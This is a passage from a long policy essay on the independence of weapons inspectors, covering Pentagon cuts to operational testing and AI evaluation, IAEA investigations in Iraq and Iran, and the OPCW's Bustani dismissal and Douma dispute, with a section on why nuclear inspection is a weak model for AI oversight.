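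Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". The sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing rules among the obstacles, though he could have meant obstacles *to* testing. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which in AI usually means that a system does what its designers and users intend.

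The board cannot waive the law on operational testing, so an expensive new weapon still needs the director's assessment whether or not it contains AI. But the manual on testing AI is only a departmental rule, so the board could presumably waive it, though it is unclear whether it has. The strategy also requires the Pentagon's digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it.

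The statute may never cover many of the new AI tools. It applies to programmes above certain cost thresholds and to any others that the director or the secretary designates. A chatbot that the Pentagon rents for its three million staff is not obviously a weapon. The director could designate it, but would need people to examine it, and a newer model might replace it before they finished.

The best argument for the strategy is that commercial models change so quickly that a thorough report on one can be obsolete by the time it is published. Hegseth wants to learn from soldiers' experience instead, with feedback "within days not years". But this method finds faults only after soldiers have started to rely on the system. He ordered measures of speed, usage, effect on missions and "objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning, but no specific measure of reliability or safety.

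Hegseth set out this policy openly, but it still restricts the scope of testing. Testing of weapons in general may be narrowing too. The Pentagon has a buying route, the "middle tier", for systems it wants to prototype or field quickly. By February 2026 the test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such projects, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and its staff feared that the services would use this route to avoid testing.

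### Fewer verdicts, but no kinder ones

The first annual report since the cut, covering fiscal year 2025, went to Congress on 13 March 2026, six weeks after the legal deadline. It compares that year's verdicts with those of the previous nine years, which allows a rough count.

| Quality assessed | Systems judged per year, 2016–24 (average) | Systems judged, 2025 | Share that passed, 2016–24 | Share that passed, 2025 |
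|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 18.6 | 11 | 53% | 36% |
| Suitability | 17.7 | 13 | 48% | 23% |
| Survivability | 14.7 | 12 | 30% | 50% |

The office therefore reached fewer verdicts than usual on all three qualities, and those on effectiveness fell the most, by about 40%. The cut can explain only part of this decline, because two-thirds of the fiscal year, which began in October 2024, had passed before Hegseth signed his order. In ten of the year's 28 evaluations, the office lacked the data for a full assessment because the tests or deployments were at an early stage. The usual figure is also an average, which doesn't show how much the number varied from year to year.

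The verdicts show no sign of political softening. The office found only four of 11 systems fully effective and three of 13 suitable. Both shares are worse than the long-run average, though the numbers are small. Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, filled his introduction to the report with praise for Hegseth's plans to speed up weapons buying. But the report also calls for a study of the expertise the Pentagon's testers lost in recent staff cuts.

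### Removing the reports from public view

On 30 July 2026 Quade's successor, Amy Henninger, restricted access to all the annual reports back to 2000. Readers now need a military identity card, which requires an FBI background check. The Pentagon justified the restriction by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Earlier that year other defence officials had blocked the public release of GAO's annual report on the F-35, for the first time in more than 20 years.

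The argument about AI has some basis, since facts that are harmless separately can be revealing together. But it makes little sense for old reports, which any foreign intelligence service could have downloaded years ago. The Pentagon also removed the reports carelessly. On 17 August, POGO found that anyone who knew the files' addresses could still access them on the website, and it made its own archive.

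The restriction applies to good and bad findings alike, but it has no end date and covers every page of every report. It also appears to break the law. Section 139 requires the director to give Congress a version that "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls", and a separate statute requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. At Henninger's nomination hearing in 2025, Warren asked her to promise that the reports would inform the public as much as possible, and she replied, "Yes, Senator. To the maximum extent possible."

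The next annual report is due by 31 January 2027. It will be the first to cover a full year after the staff cut, and it should show whether the office has examined any of the AI systems that Hegseth wants soldiers to have within 30 days. Unless the Pentagon changes its policy, Congress will be able to read the report but the public will not.

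## Nuclear inspectors in Iraq and Iran

The Pentagon's testers work for the government whose weapons they assess. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects its own member governments, and its founding treaty forbids its staff to take instructions from any of them. The treaty has not kept politics out of weapons inspection. In Iraq and Iran, governments spied through inspectors, went to war despite their findings, and decided in advance when an investigation would end.

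### How an inspection becomes a finding

The agency is best known for nuclear safeguards, the inspections and accounting it uses to check that no country diverts nuclear material to weapons. In a country that has accepted full safeguards, the process works roughly as follows.

1. The government declares its nuclear material and hands over the designs of the plants that hold it.
2. Inspectors compare the declaration with the plants' records, count and weigh the material, and install seals and cameras to reveal any changes between visits.
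3. They take samples, including wipes of walls and equipment, which laboratories examine for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium.
4. Analysts in Vienna compare the results with satellite images, published research and information from other governments.
5. The director general reports to the Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit.
6. The Board decides whether the country has broken its obligations and, if so, reports it to the UN Security Council.

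The accounting in the second step is simple. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. The inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If the inspectors measure a closing stock of 88 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, or it may be residue in the pipes or an error in the scales, so they compare the gap with the known uncertainty of their measurements.

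Under Article XII.C of the IAEA statute, inspectors who find a breach must report it to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that a breach has occurred, it must tell all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The article sets no deadline for doing so.

Under Article VII.F, staff may not "seek or receive instructions from any source external to the Agency", and member states promise not to try to influence them. But the Board is part of the agency, and the statute puts the director general under the Board's control. Governments may therefore use a Board vote to give the staff instructions that no government may give alone.

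Each outgoing Board gives seats on the next one to the member states most advanced in nuclear technology, which in practice always include the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The full membership elects another 22, mostly by rotation. The Board appoints the director general for four years, with the approval of the full membership. Members share the costs on a scale modelled on the UN's, so the United States pays the most. A country that falls two years behind on its payments can lose its vote.

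Board members, unlike the staff, act on their governments' instructions. American law requires the country's representatives at the agency to vote as the president directs, according to PolicyRisk's *Actions and Votes of Representatives*. The agency's scientists establish what happened at a site, but governments decide by majority vote whether that amounts to non-compliance.

The Board also controls publication of the director general's reports on individual countries. They are restricted until the Board releases them, though journalists usually obtain a copy within hours.

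### How spying damaged UNSCOM

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Before the war, the IAEA had concentrated on the sites Iraq declared and missed a large secret programme, so both bodies received much wider powers to search.

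UNSCOM depended on governments for much of its equipment and intelligence, and for its experts, whose home countries kept paying their salaries. Iraq kept moving documents and equipment to hide them from inspectors, using the same security units that guarded Saddam Hussein. In the mid-1990s UNSCOM began listening to those units' radio traffic. The recordings could help inspectors find hidden archives, but a government could also use them to target Saddam Hussein in an air strike.

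In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had been using this operation for its own purposes. The Washington Post reported in March that American intelligence had also placed agents and eavesdropping equipment among UNSCOM's teams without telling the commission. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, often as an excuse for obstructing them, and the accusation turned out to be partly true.

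The inspectors had already withdrawn in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and Iraq did not readmit them for almost four years. Iraq had obstructed them long before the newspaper reports, so the spying was only one cause of the breakdown. But the scandal ended what support UNSCOM still had on the Security Council, which replaced it with UNMOVIC in December 1999.

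UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, and its money came from Iraqi oil sales. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led it, accepted information from intelligence agencies but refused to give them any in return. These rules addressed the kind of spying that had taken place through UNSCOM. That spying misused access UNSCOM had obtained by promising to look only for weapons, but there is little sign that it changed the commission's findings, so a ban on altering reports would have missed it.

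### The findings of March 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, while the United States was preparing to invade. President George W. Bush's case for war included two claims that the IAEA could check. He said Iraq had sought uranium in Africa and had tried to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, answered both claims in a public meeting of the Security Council. He said the documents about a uranium deal with Niger were not authentic and the tubes were more likely for rockets. After three months of inspections, his staff had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

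Blix was more guarded. In January he had told the Security Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. In March he reported that Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and that his teams had found no evidence of the mobile biological weapons plants that American officials had described. But he still couldn't account for all of Iraq's old chemical and biological weapons, and he asked for more months to inspect.

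The invasion began 13 days later. Vice-President Dick Cheney had said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong. In 2004 an American-led team that had searched the occupied country concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

The inspectors had the evidence, a legal right to publish it and a worldwide audience, but the United States and Britain invaded Iraq anyway. Nobody altered or delayed a finding, so this was not capture. The inspectors' reports did make it easier for other members of the Security Council to refuse to authorise the war.

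The consequences for ElBaradei were modest. The United States had got the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate dismissed in 2002, and in 2005 it opposed ElBaradei's reappointment, but it found almost no support on the Board and gave up. He and the agency shared the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

### The internal assessment of 2009

By 2009 Western governments were accusing ElBaradei of hiding evidence of a weapons programme, this time in Iran. The agency had suspected since 2002 that Iranian military organisations were doing undeclared nuclear work, and it had documents that pointed to work on a warhead. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Secret Iran nuclear report*, the documents apparently came from an Iranian recruited by German intelligence, and his wife had smuggled them out of the country.

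The United States, France, Israel and other members said ElBaradei was holding back a "secret annex" on this evidence. On 9 September he told the Board that the allegation was "politically motivated and totally baseless". He added that such attempts to influence his staff violated Article VII.F (ElBaradei, in *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*).

Eight days later the Associated Press described an internal IAEA document called "Possible Military Dimension of Iran's Nuclear Program". Its story, carried by Today, reported that agency experts believed Iran could make a bomb and had worked on a missile to carry one. The IAEA replied in *Recent Media Report on Iran* (2009) that it had "no concrete proof" of an Iranian nuclear weapons programme, past or present.

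Both accounts could be true. In October the Institute for Science and International Security (2009), a research group in Washington, published longer extracts from the document. It understood the document to be a working paper by agency experts, including a nuclear weapons specialist. It also described a debate inside the agency over how much to make public. *Iran has enough data to produce nuclear bomb*, which relays a New York Times account, reports that the experts had called their conclusions tentative. Porter (2009), in *Leaked Iran Paper Based on Intel that Split IAEA*, argued that the document rested almost entirely on disputed intelligence and contained suspicions but no real evidence. Others thought the smuggled papers held too much test data to fake easily.

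ElBaradei's staff disagreed about the evidence, so he was not withholding a finding, if a finding means a conclusion that the body as a whole has reached. But a director who dislikes a conclusion can leave it in draft indefinitely. ElBaradei had seen in 2003 what governments could do with forged documents. If he withheld the paper because he feared another war, he did so in anticipation of political consequences, though for a more honourable reason than most. He could have published a short account of the evidence and the disagreement about it, which would have answered the charge of concealment without endorsing the draft.

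His successor, the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano, took a different view. He became director general in December 2009. In a cable from that October, later released by WikiLeaks, the US mission in Vienna reported that he had described himself as firmly on the American side on every key strategic decision, including how to handle Iran. He may have been flattering an important voter, and the cable gives only the American account of the conversation. Still, the cable makes it harder to attribute the change of policy that followed to science alone.

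### The 2011 annex

In November 2011 Amano sent the Board a report with an annex that set out the suspected weapons work in 12 areas, from procurement and detonators to fitting a warhead on a missile. The report described for the first time exactly what Iran was suspected of doing, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report says Iran nuclear weapons work continued til 2009*. The agency judged the information "overall, credible". It came from several governments and the agency's own work, and was consistent about technical details, people and dates. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, called the report "unbalanced, unprofessional and politically motivated".

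Ten rounds of talks about the annex between January 2012 and May 2013 failed even to settle how Iran and the agency would proceed. In February 2012 the agency asked to visit one of the most important sites, a building at the Parchin military complex. It suspected that Iran had built a steel chamber for explosives tests inside. Iran then altered the site, and satellite images showed workers covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping away the soil.

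### The 2015 assessment and the nuclear deal

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The same day, Amano and an Iranian vice-president signed a "road-map" for settling the questions in the annex. It gave Iran until 15 August to provide explanations and required both sides to finish all their work by 15 October. Amano had to deliver a final assessment by 15 December.

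The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme*, published on 2 December 2015, contradicted Iran on several important points.

| Subject | Iran's account | The agency's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | There was no coordinated weapons programme | An organisation suited to coordinating such work existed until the end of 2003 |
| Fast detonators | They were meant to prevent accidents with explosives | They had features relevant to a nuclear weapon, though such detonators also have growing civilian and military uses |
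| Computer modelling | Iran had never modelled a nuclear weapon | Iran did so before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, but incompletely |
| The Parchin building | It had always stored chemicals for making explosives | Samples and satellite images did not support this |

The agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and that some work had continued afterwards. It judged that the effort had not gone beyond feasibility studies and the acquisition of certain skills. It had no credible evidence of weapons work after 2009.

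On 15 December the Board adopted a resolution by consensus. In the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), the Board "notes" the assessment, also notes that both sides had kept to the road-map's schedule, and states that this "closes the Board's consideration of this item". It also agreed to cancel 12 earlier resolutions against Iran once inspectors had confirmed Iran's first steps under the deal. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Closes Iran's Nuclear Past, Not its Future* reports that the six powers had agreed a draft before the meeting. AFP's *UN watchdog decides to close Iran nuclear bomb probe* (2015) reports that Iran had warned it would not carry out key parts of the deal unless the Board closed the file.

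### Whether the deal cut the investigation short

Amano defended the assessment as "factual, technically sound and balanced", according to the IAEA, and the text supports him. He concluded that a country about to receive sanctions relief had worked on a nuclear weapon and had given untenable explanations. A director who wanted to please the negotiators could have been vaguer. He also wrote that Iran's alterations at Parchin had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened there. The Board made the document public the day it closed the file. How to respond to weapons work that had mostly ended 12 years earlier was a policy decision, and governments were entitled to prefer a deal that restrained Iran in future. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, welcomed the chance for the Board to turn its attention to that deal (Kerry (2015), in *Adoption of the IAEA Board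 of Governors Resolution on Iran's Nuclear Program*).

Critics replied that the evidence was incomplete. The Institute for Science and International Security said Iran's cooperation was "certainly not sufficient" to close the file (Murphy and Nasralla, 2015, *U.N. Watchdog Decides to Close Nuclear Weapons Probe of Iran*). The assessment supports this criticism. In three of the 12 areas the agency had received no new information since 2011, and in a fourth it had confirmed only that two workshops existed. Iran refused to discuss some of its modelling because the work concerned conventional weapons. Samples from Parchin contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there, and inspectors without a deadline might have asked to return.

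Later evidence supported the critics. In 2018 Israeli agents removed a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Inspectors followed up some of the leads and found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. One was Marivan, which the agency had named in its 2015 assessment as the site of a large explosives test but did not sample until 2020.

Amano seems to have reported honestly what his staff knew, but the governments restricted the scope of the investigation by limiting its time. The restriction was unusually open, because both sides published the schedule and readers could see which questions remained unanswered. The Board was less candid in its wording. It gave keeping to the schedule as its reason for closing the investigation, which is a strange reason, but it let every government vote in favour without having to say whether Iran had told the truth.

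### The report and the vote of June 2025

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits. In November 2024, at the request of Britain, France, Germany and the United States, the Board asked the director general for a comprehensive report on Iran's undeclared sites. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had succeeded Amano in 2019, sent it out on 31 May 2025. He concluded that three of these sites had belonged to a secret, organised nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material.

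On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Israel began bombing Iran the next morning, and American aircraft joined in on 22 June.

Iran's foreign ministry accused Grossi of writing a biased report that Western governments had used to prepare the ground for the attack. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered the operation the previous November, so the vote can hardly have caused it, though the timing made the charge plausible to many people. In the days after the first strikes, Grossi told interviewers that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. Iran cited this statement and asked why he had not made it earlier.

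Iran's complaint about the choice of subject is stronger than its complaint about the facts. The Western governments on the Board had commissioned a report on old sites at a moment that suited them, since their power to restore UN sanctions under the 2015 deal was due to lapse in October 2025. They were entitled to do so, and samples from the sites supported the conclusions. But the report, though accurate, mostly covered events 20 years earlier, and it arrived during an argument over whether to bomb Iran that summer. Governments can influence the effect of a finding by choosing when to ask for it.

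Governments can also choose when to act on a finding. Article XII.C required the Board to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council. The Board took under five months to do this after a similar finding in September 2005, but about 15 months this time. In June 2026, it was still only ready to consider the "timing and content" of the report, according to a resolution it passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). It referred Iran that September. The June resolution also supported a diplomatic solution, which probably explains the wait. The delay did not hide the finding, which was already public.

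### Access since the strikes

Within two weeks of the first attack, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation, and the remaining inspectors left in early July 2025. In September Grossi and Iran agreed on arrangements for their return, and by November inspectors were back at some of the sites that had not been attacked (Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*). The arrangement soon broke down. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

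In September 2026 inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station. Two months later Grossi proposed "incremental steps" towards wider access in a confidential report seen by AFP, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused to let inspectors see the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions had been met. He suspected that the request was really meant to measure how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)).

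There is no evidence for this suspicion, but after UNSCOM it isn't absurd. The Security Council needs to know which halls survived and where the uranium is, but an air force could use the same information to choose targets for another strike. Iran also has an obvious interest in keeping everyone uncertain about its uranium.

The agency's last estimate of the most sensitive part of that stock was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, as of 13 June 2025. It does not know where that material is now, or the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that being unable to rule out diversion is a failure of inspection, not proof that Iran has diverted anything, a distinction that politicians on both sides tend to blur.

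### Grossi's campaign to lead the United Nations

Throughout the second half of 2026 Grossi was also a candidate for UN secretary-general. A candidate needs nine votes in the 15-member Security Council and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. These five countries also sit on the IAEA's Board, where they had split over Iran. Grossi therefore needed the goodwill of governments that wanted different things from his reports on Iran.

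The Security Council tests support for secretary-general candidates in secret polls. No official record exists and the tellers destroy the ballots, according to The National's *UN Security Council holds first secret straw poll* (2026), so the results come from leaks. Grossi had seven supporters in July. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reports that he came second on 30 October, with nine in favour and four against. A month later he had seven in favour and eight against, and three permanent members opposed him, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. The ballots don't show which permanent members opposed him or why.

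No one has produced evidence that the director general changed a word about Iran to win votes. His November proposal for gradual steps is what a sensible inspector would suggest to a country at war, but it might also look like an attempt to please everyone. Outsiders can't tell which it was, and Iran, which already called him biased, gained another argument. Under Article VII.F, the director general must avoid "any action which might reflect on" his position. The article doesn't specify whether running for another office counts, and he stayed in his post while he campaigned.

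Ambition of this kind can influence an inspector even if no one gives him instructions. A government wanted to deny ElBaradei another term, but he could resist it because the Board had the final say and most of its members supported him. A director who wants a promotion lacks that protection because any permanent member can block him alone and in secret.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The IAEA, often proposed as a model for AI oversight, relies on a physical fact that has no equivalent in AI. A nuclear bomb needs a certain amount of plutonium or enriched uranium, which is hard to make and can be weighed, so even inspectors who distrust each other can check the amount with the same scales. The agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion, as roughly enough for one weapon. Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contained about 265 kg of that isotope,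 so the agency estimated that the stock would be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further.

AI findings leave politicians more room for argument than nuclear findings do. No unit measures how dangerous an AI model is, and test results depend on the testers' skill and how long they try, as AISI's anthrax exercise showed. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre to estimate what its owner could train, but they would learn little about what a finished model will do.

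Nuclear accounting also involves judgement. In 2011 inspectors found several kilograms of natural uranium apparently missing from the records of a Tehran laboratory. Three years later the agency decided the gap was within the margin of error. But everyone involved at least knew how large the gap and the margin were.

The second difference is that nuclear inspectors have a legal right of access, while AI developers mostly let government testers in by choice. The agency's statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for safeguarded material, and each country's agreement with the agency fills in the details. Iran shows that this right can achieve little against a government determined to ignore it, and wider rights often need further consent. In December 2003, Iran began voluntarily applying an agreement that allowed more thorough inspections,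 but it stopped in February 2006.

But the right to inspect still matters when a government refuses, because the refusal is a breach that the agency has to report. Grossi could tell the Board which sites his inspectors had not seen and for how long. Anthropic broke no rule when it released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, and the public found out from a newspaper.

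## The chemical weapons inspectorate: a dismissed director and a disputed report

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does for chemical weapons roughly what the IAEA does for nuclear material. In 2002 the United States persuaded other member states to dismiss the OPCW's first director-general. The dismissal was unlawful. After a suspected gas attack in Syria in 2018, two inspectors accused the OPCW of leaving evidence against an attack out of its report. This dispute is harder to judge, because the OPCW's main conclusion is probably right but it handled the dissenters badly.

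### What the OPCW verifies

The OPCW, based in The Hague, oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans countries from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. A new member has 30 days to declare its weapons and related sites. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find, watch the weapons being destroyed, and visit civilian chemical plants that could be put to military use. They also investigate alleged attacks.

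Inspections depend heavily on states declaring their chemical weapons honestly. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up every chemical it had declared, but 19 questions about its declaration were still open in 2026, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026). The government had named 26 sites, and the OPCW has since learned that more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons activities.

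Member states run the organisation through a Conference of all members and an Executive Council of 41. The Technical Secretariat, made up of the director-general, inspectors and other staff, does the work. As at the IAEA, its staff may not take instructions from any single government, but they answer to the Conference and the Council, where governments vote. The Conference appoints the director-general for four years, renewable once. The convention contains no explicit procedure for dismissing one.

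### The vote against José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led the OPCW since 1997. In May 2000 its members reappointed him by acclamation for a term due to end in May 2005. On 28 February 2002 the American representative criticised his management and asked him to resign. *To Ousted Boss, Arms Watchdog Was Seen as an Obstacle in Iraq* (Simons, 2013) reports Bustani's recollection that John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, came to his office and gave him 24 hours to resign.

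When he refused, the United States put a motion of no confidence to the Executive Council. Seventeen members supported it in the March vote, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed 28 votes, two-thirds of all 41 members. A State Department spokesman nevertheless argued that the vote had shown Bustani could no longer lead, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

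Washington then called for a special session of the Conference, where a motion needs two-thirds of the votes cast for or against. Abstentions, which had defeated the motion in March, do not count there. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Only about a third of the OPCW's 145 members voted to remove him.

Money probably influenced the result. The United States paid 22% of the budget, according to Brugger (2002), and Bustani later alleged that it had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He told Mother Jones (2002) that European governments gave in because they wrongly believed the OPCW would not survive without American support. The Christian Science Monitor's *US diplomatic might irks nations* reported that France abstained, although its ambassador said that multilateralism depends on the independence of international organisations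 and their leaders.

### Mismanagement or Iraq

The State Department circulated a paper with 30 complaints about Bustani. Its representative accused him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and destroying staff morale. After his dismissal, the OPCW defended the decision, adding that some members already had doubts in 2000 and had renewed his term only because nobody else was available. Bustani answered that they had had a year to find someone.

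He attributed his dismissal to his efforts to persuade Saddam Hussein's government to join the convention, which would have obliged Iraq to declare any chemical weapons and admit OPCW inspectors. UN inspectors had not been in the country since 1998, and new inspections could have complicated the case for war that the Bush administration was building partly on the claim that Iraq still had such weapons.

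The timing fits this explanation, and complaints about staff morale don't normally lead a government to demand a resignation within 24 hours. But the explanation comes mostly from Bustani, and a government can object to both a director's management and his diplomacy. In a 2013 introduction to an interview with him in The Hindu, Saxena went further, writing that Bustani could have prevented the invasion. That seems unlikely, since the United States invaded despite what other inspectors reported in March 2003.

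Whatever its motive, the dismissal was also a warning. A senior American official told The Christian Science Monitor that it set no precedent, but hoped it would "instill a greater sense of responsibility in international organizations". The head of another inspectorate could easily have taken that to mean responsibility to Washington.

### The tribunal's judgment of 2003

Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears disputes between international organisations and their staff. The OPCW argued that a staff tribunal had no authority to review a political decision by the organisation's highest body. The tribunal rejected this argument in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. It held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even if the reasons for it are political.

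The judges accepted that the special session was properly convened and that the Conference had wide powers, but they objected to how it had used those powers. The Conference had heard the American charges and Bustani's answers, but the only reason it gave in its decision was a "lack of confidence" in him, which the judges called extremely vague.

The judges' main argument was that dismissal at will would threaten officials' independence by leaving them "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". A fixed term protects the head of an international body because governments that dislike the head's decisions have to wait for the term to end. If they could end it whenever they liked, the head would have to keep them happy, and the ban on taking instructions would mean little. The judges allowed that grave misconduct might justify removal, but only after the accused had a chance to present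 a defence before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the charges only before the governments that were about to vote on them.

Before the vote, the OPCW's legal adviser had gone further than the tribunal later did, advising that the director-general could not be removed at all during his term (OPCW, *Forwarding the Legal Adviser’s Opinion Presented for Information to the Director-General*, 2002). But the adviser worked for Bustani, and the tribunal's narrower rule is easier to defend, since no organisation should have to keep a corrupt director for four years.

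The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he meant to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries. He did not ask for his job back. The Conference had appointed Rogelio Pfirter, an Argentine diplomat, to the post on 25 July 2002, six days after Bustani filed his complaint.

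The judgment also could not revive his talks with Iraq, which the United States had invaded four months earlier. The OPCW paid the compensation, so its members presumably shared the cost, including Brazil and the other states that had voted against the dismissal. A law-journal *Casenote* points out that the head of an international organisation is both an employee and the holder of an office. The tribunal compensated the director as an employee, but the governments that had removed him from office kept the successor they had chosen.

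### Douma and the two reports

On 7 April 2018 more than 40 people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, in what looked like a gas attack. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syrian sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the scene. Russia, Syria's ally, claimed that rebels had staged the attack. Several of the OPCW's most powerful members had therefore publicly committed to an account of what happened before its Fact-Finding Mission had reached a conclusion. The OPCW also came under covert pressure that April, when four Russian intelligence agents were caught trying to hack its wifi from a car park beside its headquarters.

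The mission published an interim report on 6 July 2018. Laboratories had found possible signs of chlorine but no nerve agent. The final report, of 1 March 2019, contained three main conclusions of different strengths (Al-Bab, 2019). There were "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The chemical was "likely" to have been chlorine gas, and it was "possible" that the gas had come from two yellow cylinders found in the town, one on a balcony and one on a bed beneath a hole in the roof.

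The mission named no attacker, because its mandate covered only whether an attack had taken place.

### The power to name an attacker

Governments had already decided to fill this gap. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN had been assigning blame for attacks in Syria, but it closed in 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal. On 27 June 2018 the OPCW's Conference, again at a special session, voted to let the Secretariat identify perpetrators. The new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It took up cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons had been used or probably used, but the joint investigation had reached no final conclusion, according to the OPCW (2023).

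Russia and Syria called the team illegal. Russia had an obvious interest in keeping the question of blame in the Security Council, where it has a veto. But its objection was not absurd, since a majority had voted to give the inspectors a far more political task without amending the treaty. Two points support the team's legality. It is not a court, and cannot assign criminal responsibility or make a final finding that a country has broken the convention. The tribunal in Bustani's case had also read the Conference's powers broadly, though on a different question.

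This widened the inspectors' scope, which is rare in cases of political pressure. It also showed how artificial the old restriction was. The rebels had no air force, so an inspector who wrote that an aircraft had dropped a cylinder would have all but cleared them of blame.

### The leaked engineering assessment

In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of British academics who doubted the official account, published a leaked 15-page paper by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson had studied the two cylinders and concluded that they had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would mean that rebels had probably faked the scene.

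According to SABC News, director-general Fernando Arias said the mission had left the paper out because it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the mission's remit. Henderson had been told to give it to the new team instead. *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled* called this reason fallacious. The criticism has some merit, because the mission had to establish whether there was an attack at all, and that depends partly on whether the cylinders fell or were carried in. The mission wrote in its report that the cylinders had "impacted" the buildings but, as Al-Bab put it, "tiptoed around" how they had come to do so.

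The OPCW's own experts gave it a better reason not to rely on Henderson's paper. In late 2018 the mission consulted three independent specialists in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy, who used computer models of the impacts. Henderson had not seen their work. His paper is dated 27 February 2019, two days before the final report came out, so the mission could hardly have weighed it properly.

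Henderson's authority to write the document is disputed. According to Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 2* (2020), he claimed that he had been assigned to analyse the cylinders' ballistics and was then excluded from the work. The OPCW replied that he had never belonged to the mission and had played a minor supporting role. But it conceded that he had accompanied the mission to sites in Douma, taken measurements, and later been asked to work out what further studies of the cylinders required.

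### The toxicologists' opinion

The other dissenter, Brendan Whelan, had belonged to the mission and was the main author of its first draft. He stayed at the command post in Damascus because he lacked the training to enter Douma. The OPCW published 34 of the draft's more than 100 pages as its interim report and held back the rest for further analysis. Maté (2026), a journalist who has campaigned on the dissenters' behalf, writes that senior officials first tried to issue a doctored version and that Whelan stopped them by protesting. The OPCW says Whelan raised concerns but then confirmed in writing that he agreed with the text it released. Both accounts could be true if the published version was a compromise.

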